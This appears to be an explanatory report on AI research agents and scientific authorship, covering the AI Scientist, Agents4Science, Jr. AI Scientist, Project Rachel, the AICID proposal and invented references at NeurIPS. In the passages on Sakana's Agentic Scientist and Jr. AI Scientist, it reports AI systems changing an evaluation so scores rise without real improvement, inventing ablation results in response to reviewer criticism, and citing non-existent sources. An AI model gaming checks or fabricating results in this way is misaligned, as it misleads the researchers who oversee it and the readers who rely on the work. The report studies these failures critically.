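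### What the people have to do

Resnik and colleagues assign three duties to scientists who use AI research agents:

1. **Oversee and manage the agent.** Scientists should stay involved throughout and treat the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting some mistakes and giving critical feedback.
2. **Disclose what it did.** A paper should give the system's name, version and training data, and state its precise contribution, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them.
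3. **Be accountable after publication.** This includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

They recognise that this last duty may seem harsh, since we don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for what a student does. But a student can also answer for their own conduct. If an AI agent fabricates data, only a human can answer for it.

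They also use the duty of oversight to answer the objection that some papers could have no eligible author. In their example, a scientist gives an agent a project, returns two weeks later to a finished draft, revises it and sends it to a journal. The agent cannot be an author because it is not accountable, and the scientist may have contributed too little to be one.

Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the beginning. Failing that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. These tasks are useful, but requiring people to add work to qualify as authors may also encourage token work. Hurshman et al. (2025) argue instead that either journals should recognise such use of AI by human authors as legitimate, or the criteria for authorship need fundamental revision.

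Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, calls the authorless paper a "pseudo-problem". Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and signed the 2023 editors' statement. He now argues that editors cannot establish who or what wrote a manuscript and should concentrate on judging its content. In his view, they need only a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Someone who has checked and approved a largely AI-written manuscript could be its guarantor.

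### Alternatives to authorship

Whether a guarantor or some other arrangement could replace authorship for AI-assisted work depends on what a byline is for. Habgood-Coote distinguishes five functions: a byline allocates credit; creates a responsible speaker who asserts the paper's claims and must defend or retract them; helps readers judge credibility; supports accountability; and creates a marketplace in which researchers compete for recognition. The table shows how well four alternatives preserve these functions when an AI system has done part of the work.

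| Alternative | Credit | Responsible speaker | Credibility | Accountability | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Some | No | A little | No | Barely |
| Methods statement | Little | No | Yes | Helps investigators | No |
| Contributor roles | Yes | No | Yes | Only if people are named as checkers | Only if employers and funders use them |
| Human guarantor | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

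An acknowledgement does little for a contributor's career. Kiermer and colleagues note that committees assessing researchers have no robust way to take non-author contributors into account. This matters to a technician who spent months running an AI system, but it does not harm the system itself, which has no career.

In a methods statement, the AI system appears as a tool. Resnik and colleagues compare it to statistical software or an electron microscope, whose details readers need in order to evaluate and reproduce the research. *AI and authorship* asks for the tool's version, provider, period of use and specific tasks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) would add the system's instructions and its sampling parameters, which affect how much its answers vary. But a tool gets no credit for ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that if an AI system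 originated the decisive hypothesis, denying it any named acknowledgement could obscure how the discovery happened.

Contributor roles handle this better. The CRediT taxonomy is a standard list of roles, such as conceptualisation, software and formal analysis, that journals use to record what each person did. Kiermer and colleagues stress that it does not determine who is an author. An AI system could therefore have an entry without a place on the byline. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a "machine contribution statement" along these lines. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Robert Braun has proposed a version called CRediT-AI, which specifies where AI shaped each human contribution.

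A list of roles can omit who checked the work. An entry such as "data analysis: AI agent" identifies the contributor but not a person whom readers can question. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* therefore proposes "accountability mapping", which specifies the human responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

Naming a guarantor gives readers someone to question but does not show who did the work. The guarantor's signature shows only that they accept the consequences of an error, not that they looked for one. Schuklenk reports that some authors send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week, and nothing would stop them from signing a warrant for each. In *Beyond AI disclosure*, Tursunbayeva (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring a named human who can reconstruct and defend each claim. The thousand-author paper could meet it only by naming different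 people for different claims.

Habgood-Coote would replace the single status of author with four roles: contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor. His own paper lists 41 contributors, including himself, and names only him in the other three roles. Under this scheme, an AI system could be a contributor without being the guarantor. But Kiermer and colleagues are wary of replacing authorship with contributorship, because contributors may lose the credit that counts towards hiring and promotion, and separating credit from accountability could weaken both.

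A journal could avoid that problem by keeping the byline as it is and adding a contribution statement. In the wrong-dose case, the statement would record that the agent extracted the doses, a technician ran the agent, the postdoctoral researcher checked the doses against the original trials, and the head of the laboratory was the guarantor. If nobody had checked the doses, the authors would have to leave that entry blank or lie, and an editor could ask about a blank entry before publication.

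## Papers written mostly by AI, signed by people or by the AI

Some AI research agents now produce whole papers, from the idea to the reference list. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that built one of the best-known systems, has followed the journals' rule against AI authors and published its research on these systems under human names. In October 2025, the online conference Agents4Science instead required an AI system to be the first author of every paper it accepted. The two are reasonable to compare because most of the work in both was computational research on AI itself.

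### How The AI Scientist works

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university researchers in Britain and Canada. A user gives it a broad topic in machine learning, and it then works through four phases:

1. It proposes hypotheses, each with a plan for testing it. It searches a database of academic papers and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.
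2. It writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the system records the error and tries to fix it. If the code works, a model that can read images checks the resulting graphs for faults such as missing labels. Several versions run in parallel, and the system builds on the best one, first to get a working prototype, then to tune it, run the main experiments and test what each component contributes.
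3. It writes the paper from its notes and graphs, searches for related work and records a reason for each citation.
4. A separate AI reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into one verdict.

The whole process typically takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours. The version that Lu and colleagues describe runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Sakana AI developed the system but not the models that do most of its work.

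### The workshop test

The team sent three of the system's papers through ordinary peer review at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites papers on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that failed.

ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew that an AI system had produced a few of the 43 papers, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. One of the three AI-generated papers, about a training technique that had not worked, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two papers scored below it.

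According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's first account, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), adds that the organisers skipped their usual final review and could in theory have rejected it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference. It found some "embarrassing citation errors", such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997).

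The two accounts differ slightly on how much people did. Sakana AI wrote in 2025 that it "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers. Lu and colleagues say that people filtered the most promising outputs at each stage. They argue that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same papers and many others, at greater cost. That is probably true of the text, which nobody edited. But someone still had to decide which papers deserved a reviewer's time and whether the code did what each paper described, and the team did not leave that to the system.

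Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers, whatever the reviewers thought, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating fully automated work. Zhavoronkov, by contrast, had listed ChatGPT as an author in order to set a precedent. Withdrawing the three papers also meant that nobody had to settle who their authors were. The papers contained no text written by people, so they came close to the authorless paper that Resnik and colleagues want to prevent.

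### Eight human authors in *Nature*

*Nature* published the team's description of the system in March 2026. The byline lists eight people and no AI system. The contribution statement lists who built each part, who read the AI-written papers to select the submissions and who checked their code. Six of the eight authors declare that they work for Sakana AI or consult for it. A reader who doubts the workshop result can therefore see whom to ask and what those people might gain from it.

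The successful workshop paper appears in the supplementary material as an example of the system's output, much as Kung and colleagues published ChatGPT's answers as data. Sakana AI (2026) also watermarks all of the system's papers so readers can tell where they came from, and recommends that other researchers do the same.

Responsibility for this work is fairly easy to assign because the same people developed the system, ran it and wrote the *Nature* paper. That will not usually be the case. Sakana AI has released the code, and most people who run it will know much less than its developers about how it goes wrong.

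### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI's next system is meant to work either alone or with researchers. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) report that a paper made with a development version was accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. The paper's three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. Lange and colleagues describe the system as a tool that human researchers used, and write that the human authors "remain responsible for its methods, claims, authorship, and disclosure".

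The paper is about error diffusion, an old way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. People chose the topic and benchmarks and wrote rules that any solution had to satisfy, including one that stopped the AI system from covertly using backpropagation. The system devised the technique that extended error diffusion from two categories to many, ran the experiments and drafted the manuscript. A human who had done this much would have a strong claim to authorship.

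Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked whether the code tested the intended hypotheses and whether the tables and figures matched the code's results. They also looked up every reference to confirm that it existed and supported the sentence citing it. They removed several that did not, and added the original work on error diffusion, which the system had left out and which survives only on an archived web page. They also changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that it "performs on par with" it.

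These checks changed fairly little of the text. Before submission, the researchers deleted about 11% of the words in the system's draft and added new text equal to about 18% of its length. They then made roughly twice as many changes in response to the reviews. But word counts are a poor measure of responsibility, since the change to "performs on par with" removed a false claim by altering only a few words.

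Other experiments with the system produced an error that was harder to see. Lange and colleagues asked it to improve how a language model learns to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one coding agent, the system also changed the test, letting the model answer each problem several times and scoring the majority answer instead of a single one. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions had not required the test to stay the same, and the automatic checks did not flag the change. The researchers found it only when they audited the programs by hand.

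The system caused the false improvement, but the people who wrote the instructions had left a gap in them and had a duty to look for it. Lange and colleagues accept this, writing that human researchers remain responsible for specifying tasks precisely and verifying that the results match their full intent.

### What a human author has to catch

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) document many more such errors in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their system, built at the University of Tokyo, imitates a student who has just joined a laboratory. It takes a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, tries changes until the results beat the original, and writes up the improvement. The researchers used it to generate six new papers from each of three published ones, with the original authors' permission, and selected one from each set.

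An AI reviewer gave the three papers the researchers selected an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for papers from the best rival system. Some papers the researchers hadn't selected scored even higher, but when they read these, they found more false numbers and claims than in the three they had selected.

The feedback was one cause of the invented results. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which test what each part of a method contributes, the system often invented some, and its score went up. The researchers told it in capital letters not to invent data, but it still tended to do so unless they also gave it detailed, well-organised records of the real experiments. Even with both measures, two of the three selected papers describe additional experiments that the system never ran.

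Other errors were in the experiments. One project was about distinguishing images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. By convention, the test program processes the two kinds in separate batches. The system adjusted its scores using statistics from each batch, which leaked information about the answer because every batch contained only one kind of image. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would immediately recognise the mistake. Someone from another field who saw only the improved score would probably miss it.

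Peer reviewers who see only the manuscript have no reliable way to detect an invented ablation study. An author can detect it, but only by comparing the result files with the text. Miyai and colleagues therefore advise against using their system, or similar ones, to prepare real conference submissions, and say that human authors must check all the content before publication. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the Sakana AI team's abstract for the ICLR workshop, describes verifying AI outputs as "time-intensive". An author who signs without checking saves most of that time, and readers cannot tell from the byline whether the author checked.

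### A conference that required an AI first author

Miyai and colleagues also sent papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, a conference organised by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI. The conference rejected the papers, partly because they showed only small improvements and made too few comparisons with other methods. The organisers told participants that the AI should be the primary contributor, "akin to a sole first author", and do the coding, figures and writing. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but had to document their contributions. The conference also welcomed papers written without any human input.

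Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 papers, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. All 48 had an AI model as first author, and about a quarter credited more than one model.

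Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done, using four categories:

- **A:** people did at least 95%.
- **B:** people did between 50% and 95%.
- **C:** AI did between 50% and 95%.
- **D:** AI did at least 95%.

They gave a separate answer for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. In the wrong-dose case, for example, the authors might have answered A for the hypothesis, C for the design, and D for the analysis and the writing. The answers are rough estimates, since it is not obvious what 95% of a hypothesis would be. But a D for analysis still shows readers that AI did nearly all of it, which the sentence "we used an AI agent" does not.

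The most common pattern among submissions was D at all four stages. These fully AI-driven papers made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues think this drop suggests that better papers tended to involve more human work. That is plausible, but 14.9% is only about seven papers, so chance could explain much of the difference. On a looser measure, the shares were nearly equal. AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

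According to the same figures, people did most of the work in at least one stage of more than two-fifths of submissions, although the AI was supposed to be the main author. This was usually an early stage. David Powers of Flinders University, who attended, told Scimex (*First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers*, 2025) that fewer than a third of submissions gave D for the hypothesis, compared with more than half for the writing.

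### References that nobody could find

The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference and flagged any it could not match. In 142 of the 253 papers, about 56%, it flagged at least one reference that the AI might have invented.

The program can flag references that exist. For example, the archived web page that Lange and colleagues added to their bibliography is real, but a program like this might well have failed to find it. The program also misses real references that do not support the claim. Miyai and colleagues found many irrelevant sources, but no invented ones, in the three Jr. AI Scientist papers they released. The 44% figure is therefore not the share of papers with sound references.

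Bianchi and colleagues conclude that invented references remain widespread and require "careful checking by human co-authors". The AI was first author on these papers, yet the organisers did not suggest that the first author should do the checking. An AI agent could certainly look up references, since the organisers' own program did. But if it reported that all of them were fine and was wrong, the readers would still need a person to answer for the mistake. (The sanctions for invented references come later.)

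### Do bans encourage concealment?

According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), almost all journals and conferences prohibit AI authors, which gives researchers a reason to "hide or minimize AI's contributions". Nobody can then study how well AI does research, so the organisers put AI systems on the byline. James Zou, one of the organisers, also blamed stigma for this concealment, in remarks quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*.

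An obvious reply is that journals can ban AI authors and still let researchers disclose AI use. The ICMJE bans AI authors and requires disclosure, and the JCI promises not to penalize authors for using AI. A researcher who hides a chatbot's work from such a journal is breaking the disclosure rule, and could comply without adding the chatbot to the byline. If researchers hide AI use because of stigma, an AI first author might make things worse at a journal whose editors and readers find the idea ridiculous.

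But the organisers could make a better argument than the one about stigma. Banning AI authors while requiring human authors to contribute substantially gives people an incentive to conceal the AI's work. Suppose a team sent a paper with D at all four stages to a journal that follows ICMJE, and disclosed everything. The AI could not be an author, and the people, having done at most 5% of each stage, might not qualify either. They could lose the publication by being honest, while a team that described the AI's work as "assistance" would probably keep it. At Agents4Science, about 59 submissions disclosed this pattern without penalty. A journal could remove the incentive without naming the AI as an author, for instance by accepting a human guarantor, as Schuklenk proposes.

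Disclosure at Agents4Science was more detailed than in most journals. The organisers published the answers, and many authors also described what had gone wrong. One complained that a high proportion of the AI's references were invented or only loosely related to the text. Powers found this disclosure far more useful than a ban on AI involvement in research, though most journals' bans are narrower than that. Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney called the conference an important step towards a more open dialogue about AI in science before it took place, and said afterwards that its transparency had helped to break a taboo.

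The answers may not be accurate, because authors rated themselves and Bianchi and colleagues do not report comparing the ratings with system logs. Authors were no longer under pressure to understate AI's role, but the entry rules created some pressure to overstate it. Many still admitted that people had led a stage, which suggests that this pressure was not overwhelming.

The conference's results also don't show that naming the AI improved disclosure, because the AI byline and the detailed questions were introduced together, and the questions alone could account for any improvement. Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology told *Nature* that a better test of AI reviewers would be for an existing conference to assign human or AI reviewers at random, as Smithsonian magazine reports. Bylines could be tested in a similar way, by asking every author the same questions, letting a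 randomly chosen half name the AI, and comparing both groups' answers with the logs. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a checklist like theirs, which journals could do now without lifting their ban on AI authors.

### The critics

Most critics objected to calling an AI system an author and said less about disclosure. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney told Scimex that equating AI agents with human scientists was a "category error". He accepts that AI tools can help with data analysis, but thinks research depends on human interpretation and argument. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University argued that responsible practice means not attributing human characteristics to AI, and that the exercise should have been an experiment or demonstration within a conference led by people.

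De Silva's suggestion would have kept most of what the organisers wanted. They could have collected the same papers, asked the same questions and published the same reviews, while listing the AI as the system under study. They would have lost the chance to see whether researchers behave differently when the AI gets the credit, but their design could not have shown this anyway.

Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington told Science Media Centre Spain that the conference was acceptable if people understood it as an experiment, but that it would breach New Zealand guidelines if it presented substantive research. Those guidelines, which Knott helped to write, make human researchers responsible for research outputs. However, a paper can be part of an experiment and also present substantive research. One of the three prizewinning papers studied car towing in San Francisco and found that waiving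 high fees helped people on low incomes keep their vehicles. A city official who read it would want to know whether that was true, even if the conference was an experiment.

### Whose duties changed

In the towing study, the AI repeatedly gave the wrong date for when the fee waiver took effect, and Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the error by going back to the original source, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025). Fong would have had to make the same check if the paper had credited the AI only in the acknowledgements.

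Agents4Science asked less of its authors than a journal would, because they never had to reply to reviewers or revise the paper. When asked what would happen if both the AI author and the AI reviewers missed a mistake, the conference replied that studying errors would be instructive and invited the community to point them out. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it moves some of the checking to readers and none to the AI.

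The AI did not keep even the credit for long. The conference's website credits the prizewinning paper *Simulating Two-Sided Job Marketplaces with AI Agents* to four people and no AI system (Agents4Science, 2025). Bianchi and colleagues cite it as the work of "Terragni, S. et al.", after Silvia Terragni of the company Upwork, and their own report has five human authors. The conference also let authors submit their papers elsewhere afterwards. At a journal with the usual rule against AI authors, the human authors would have to remove the AI from the byline and take responsibility for the paper themselves.

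Terragni's paper also raises a problem that remains whether people or the AI sign it. ChatGPT proposed the idea, and AI did most of the work at every stage. Powers told Scimex that the AI systems had contributed expertise in economics that the team of computer scientists lacked. An economics professor who reviewed the paper for the conference thought the results were well supported, but a reviewer does not have to answer readers' questions. If an economist later found a fault in the model, Terragni and her colleagues would have to reply, and would first need to learn the economics or find someone who knew it.

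## Rachel So, an AI with a scholarly identity

Rachel So is an AI author with a human-sounding name. Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal created it for Project Rachel to see how journals, databases and other researchers would treat it. They gave it an email address, a Google Scholar profile and, from March 2025, a growing list of papers. Unlike readers of the Agents4Science papers, who knew that every first author was an AI model, Rachel So's readers were not warned. The researchers call the project action research, in which researchers intervene in the system they are studying and record what happens.

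### How the papers reached readers

AI generated So's papers, which review the literature on subjects such as ghost authorship, pen names and the detection of AI-written text. They read like the output of a tool that searches academic databases and summarizes what it finds. The researchers hosted the papers on the project's own website, and Google Scholar indexed them. No journal editor had to accept them, so publishers' bans on AI authors did not apply.

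The first page of *AI Co-authorship in Academic Publishing* (So, 2025) gives only So's name, an email address and the year. Nine pages later, the acknowledgements consist of one sentence: "Generative AI has been used to prepare this manuscript." A human author might write the same after asking a chatbot to tidy the English. The only stronger hint that So is an AI is a short biography on the last page, which begins, "Rachel So is an AI scientist." Even that is ambiguous, because people who study AI also call themselves AI scientists, and the biography refers to So as "she".

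*Publisher Guidelines on AI-Assisted Scholarly Writing* (So, 2025), dated 8 November, has the biography but no acknowledgement. It doesn't name the AI tool that wrote it, although it reports that Elsevier requires authors to name any AI tool they used and explain how and why.

### A citation and an invitation

A student cited one of So's papers in a bachelor's thesis, and an editor at the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a manuscript. The invitation is more serious than the citation because reviewers read confidential work and influence whether a journal publishes it. It suggests that nobody at the journal had checked who So was, and it doesn't show that the editor had read So's papers.

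This is a single case with nothing to compare it to. An invented human with similar papers on a similar website might have received the same invitation, in which case the result reflects how journals choose reviewers and has little to do with AI. Fake reviewers existed before Rachel So. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles with false identities, which researchers used to get favourable reviews of their own papers. Project Rachel could have posted comparable papers under an obviously artificial name, such as "Research Agent 7", to see whether anyone cited or invited that author too.

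The researchers are also vague about how much So published. Their abstract gives "10+ papers between March and October 2025", but their reference list contains fifteen of So's papers, at least one of them from November. *AICID*, the later proposal by Vidal and Monperrus, gives the total as "over a dozen". The figures are compatible, but a study of one author's publication record should give an exact count. The reference list causes another problem, since an index that includes the researchers' report could credit So with fifteen citations from So's own creators.

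### The ethical defence

The student and the editor did not know that they were part of an experiment. The researchers argue in their defence that AI is already disrupting publishing, that theoretical analysis alone would leave academics unprepared, and that a carefully documented case gives the debate some evidence. This defence has some merit. If an editor knows that a reviewer is fake, researchers cannot learn whether the journal would have noticed. Social scientists send employers fictitious job applications for much the same reason.

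But the need for evidence justifies deceiving people only if the experiment can supply it, and an experiment with one author and no comparison could supply little. The researchers could also have deceived fewer people. Sakana AI's team got permission from the workshop's organisers, warned reviewers that some papers were AI-generated, and withdrew its papers afterwards. Project Rachel could have approached a publisher in advance without telling individual editors. The project still hosts So's papers, and its web page, *Rachel So's Papers*, repeats the ambiguous biography but now cites the report on the experiment.

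The researchers recommend a stricter standard than they followed. They write that AI systems should never be ghostwriters, because hiding an AI author misleads readers about where ideas came from, just as hiding a human author does. Rachel So was not a ghostwriter in the usual sense, because So was named on the papers. But readers who took So for a woman who used a chatbot were just as misled about where the ideas came from.

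### Who was responsible for So's papers?

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal operated So. They decided to have the papers written and put online, so they had a duty to check them, although none of the three was on the byline.

So's paper on publishers' guidelines promises an analysis of eleven publishers but names only nine. A careful reader would want to know whether two publishers are missing or someone miscounted. Before the researchers revealed the experiment in November 2025, that reader could have written to So's email address but could not have known who, if anyone, would answer. The DOIs (permanent document identifiers) of So's papers contain the letters "kth", after the Stockholm university where Monperrus works, but few readers would have known from this whom to contact. Monperrus and his co-authors cited the paper in their own report as a source on publishers' policies.

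Another paper, *Policy of Academic Journals Towards AI-generated Content* (So), concludes that responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work "remains with human researchers", but no human researcher's name appears on it. The three researchers did follow this principle in their own report. They are its authors, credit Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 with drafting some of the text, and accept full responsibility for all of it.

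Unlike Rachel So, the fictitious Camille Noûs shared the byline with the researchers who added the name, so readers could question them. So's case is closer to the Vioxx studies, in which Merck put forward academics whose names drew attention away from the people behind the papers, though readers could at least find those academics.

### The article Spinellis did not write

So's papers named no person as author, but an AI-generated article named Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor in Athens who had nothing to do with it. In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) recounts that the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" under his name and university affiliation in December 2023. He found out when a colleague who had seen the article on Google Scholar asked him to summarise it for a newsletter. Dominy (2026),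 in *Identity Theft in Academia*, dates the request to September 2024 and reports that the article had been cited three times.

Spinellis concluded that AI had written the article. Its structure was formulaic, it lacked the empirical evidence it claimed to contain, and the text never cited the references, though they were real. An AI detector gave it a score of 100%. After he discussed the article on social media and alerted the journal's other authors, the journal's website went offline, then came back with only that article removed. When he wrote his account, the article's DOI was still registered and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar still had a copy.

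Spinellis downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles before the website went offline, and he read the 53 that seemed to have the fewest in-text citations. He judged that AI had generated at least 48 of them. This share can't be applied to the whole journal, because he chose the most suspicious articles, and the ten he read from among those with the most citations all seemed to be human work.

The AI-generated articles seemed to serve two purposes. Some carried the names of professors at well-known universities, probably to make the journal look respectable. At least two of these professors had died years earlier, and several articles gave wrong email addresses, which made readers less likely to reach the supposed authors. Other articles named people who apparently wanted publications for their CVs. One author told Spinellis that the editors may have been publishing ready-made articles and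 then inviting researchers to add their names. Dominy describes the articles with stolen names as the predominant group, but this can't be right, because Spinellis found them only among the journal's first 52 articles.

Spinellis is a legal person, and anyone could have asked him to defend the article. But he had not contributed to it, approved it or agreed to be accountable for it, so he meets none of the ICMJE criteria. The people who wrote it and put his name on it were responsible for it, as was the publisher. Spinellis used the records of the DOI agency Crossref to trace the publisher to an organisation in Lombok, Indonesia, that was behind eleven journals. He owed readers no explanation, but he had to give one to protect his reputation, and he was well enough known for colleagues to believe him. He points out that a young researcher applying for a job among strangers might not be believed,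 and that a journal's formal retraction of such an article also becomes attached to the victim's name.

A famous victim can get a fake paper taken down faster. When the cardiologist Eric Topol found his name on one in April 2026 and alerted his followers, the paper, the journal and its publisher disappeared within hours. The journal had also listed two researchers as editors without their consent, and Topol's warning made them look like accomplices. One of them, Zarnie Khadjesari, had to defend herself on social media.

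### An identifier for AI contributors

In July 2026, Vidal and Monperrus proposed a remedy for the problem that Rachel So had illustrated. *AICID*, short for AI Contributor IDentifier, is modelled on ORCID, a system that has issued more than 25 million identifiers to researchers so that databases can tell apart people with the same name. ORCID accepts only humans. The proposal takes no position on whether journals should accept AI authors, and sets five requirements:

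1. Every AICID links to the ORCID of at least one human operator, who must log in with that ORCID to register the AI system.
2. Each AICID belongs to a single AI system and persists over time. The operator decides whether an upgraded system is still the same one.
3. The record includes the model or system, its version, the operator and the date of creation.
4. Publishers can put the AICID in an article's metadata, so that databases can flag AI-authored work without anyone reading the text.
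5. The registry is public, and both people and software can search it.

A record would also give the agent's name and type, and list its papers, datasets and software. A nonprofit would run the registry and settle disputes. So far there is only an early prototype.

Vidal and Monperrus write that if an AI author's paper contains fabricated data, the linked ORCID "identifies the responsible party". More accurately, it identifies the person to ask, who may not be to blame. The record also has no field for whoever checked the work or for the operator's employer, though an ORCID profile may list the employer.

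Resnik and colleagues reject letting an AI system be the author while a human answers for it, even if editors can't tell who or what wrote a text. They point out that editors could never reliably tell a researcher's prose from a paid writer's, and that this did not make ghost authorship acceptable. This is a good argument for keeping rules about who wrote a paper, but a weaker one against AICID, which would reveal the writer.

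### How a retraction would work

Suppose the laboratory in the wrong-dose case had listed only its AI agent on the byline, with an AICID. The pharmacist who notices the tenfold error looks up the identifier in the registry and finds the agent's version and the ORCID of the technician who registered it. She writes to the journal, which contacts the technician and asks for the agent's logs and the original trial reports. If the dose is wrong, the journal corrects or retracts the paper. The journal could then search the registry for the agent's other papers and warn readers that the same fault might have affected those papers.

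The proposal would provide only the link to the operator, and the journal would have to do the rest. But the link would at least show who ran the agent, which disclosure statements aren't required to do.

### How it could fail

The link is only as reliable as ORCID. Someone can register by confirming an email address, so a dishonest operator could invent a researcher, obtain an ORCID for them and register an AI system in their name. Vidal and Monperrus concede that AI identities have already obtained identifiers from existing systems with lax checks, and the Project Rachel report called for stronger authentication at ORCID. Under Spinellis's proposal, ORCID would confirm each person's identity, authors would have to log in to approve the link between a paper and their name, and universities would vouch for their staff. The publisher JMIR is developing a registry of verified researchers with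 a similar aim. With such checks, a journal could still print Spinellis's name on the article, but a database could show that he had never approved it.

Even a verified operator may be the wrong person to ask. AICID requires at least one operator but doesn't distinguish their roles when there are several. The technician may have run the agent, while the postdoctoral researcher wrote its instructions and the head of the laboratory decided that nobody needed to check the doses. Thousands of laboratories may also use the same commercial agent. If the developer registers it once, the pharmacist reaches a company that never saw the paper. If every laboratory registers its own copy, she finds the right laboratory, but the papers affected by a fault in the agent are spread across thousands of identifiers. Searching by model and version would help, and so would naming the operator separately for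 each paper.

Models also change, and one operator might request a new AICID for each new model while another keeps the old one because the upgrade makes little difference to the work. *AICID* suggests asking the AI agent for its view. So's paper on co-authorship quotes the philosophers Barton Moffatt and Alicia Hall, who argue against AI authors partly because AI tools lack "persistent identities". Under AICID, the operator would largely decide whether an identity persists. If an operator replaced the model and updated the record, readers might no longer know which version wrote an older paper. Journals could prevent this by storing the version with each article, which the proposal allows. An operator could also abandon an identifier with three retractions and register a new one, but both records would show the same ORCID, so a journal that searched by operator would find both.

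The hardest problem is that people can opt out. Vidal and Monperrus say that AICID would make disclosure enforceable instead of voluntary. Yet they also suggest that publishers could use it to reject AI-authored manuscripts on submission, which would work only if the submitter had declared an AICID. Someone who expects a rejection can leave the field empty and put a human name on the paper, so a missing AICID would not show that a person wrote the paper. Publishers who want operators to register would have to offer them something in return, such as a route to publication that doesn't require a human to pose as the author.

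Project Rachel's researchers would presumably have registered So, since they intended to reveal the experiment anyway, but the journal that used Spinellis's name would not have. It had already obtained a valid serial number and genuine DOIs while publishing articles under the names of dead professors.

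## Invented references and the rules on research misconduct

A language model asked for a source may give a believable title, authors and journal for an article that doesn't exist, and a researcher who doesn't look it up passes the false reference on to readers. Invented references were a problem at Agents4Science, but they also appear in papers whose only named authors are people. They mislead readers whether the author was careless or lied, but the rules on research misconduct treat carelessness and lying very differently.

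### One hundred references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report 100 confirmed invented references in 51 papers, though one of their headings and Fortune (2026) give the number of papers as 53. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

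Shmatko and colleagues list which details of each reference did not match a real publication, such as the title, authors, journal volume or DOI. Some of the invented references are easy to spot, but most look ordinary. One paper credits a study of web-browsing agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cites "Firstname Lastname and Others". A more ordinary example is in a paper on user behaviour, which cites an article on recommendation systems with three authors, a conference, page numbers and a DOI, though neither the article nor the DOI exists. At least thirteen of the 100 references come from a single paper.

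Not every entry is clearly an AI's invention. One reference leaves two authors off a real paper and adds somebody who did not write it. Another combines one real paper's title with a different paper's authors and year. A person with a messy bibliography file could make either mistake. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in a high count. But a person seems unlikely to produce a fake DOI for a fake article by accident.

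About 1% of the papers were affected. NeurIPS told Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An experiment can indeed be sound even if the bibliography is not, but a reader who finds a fake reference cannot tell whether the authors checked their experiment more carefully. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS policy makes invented references grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, and ICLR's policy is similar.

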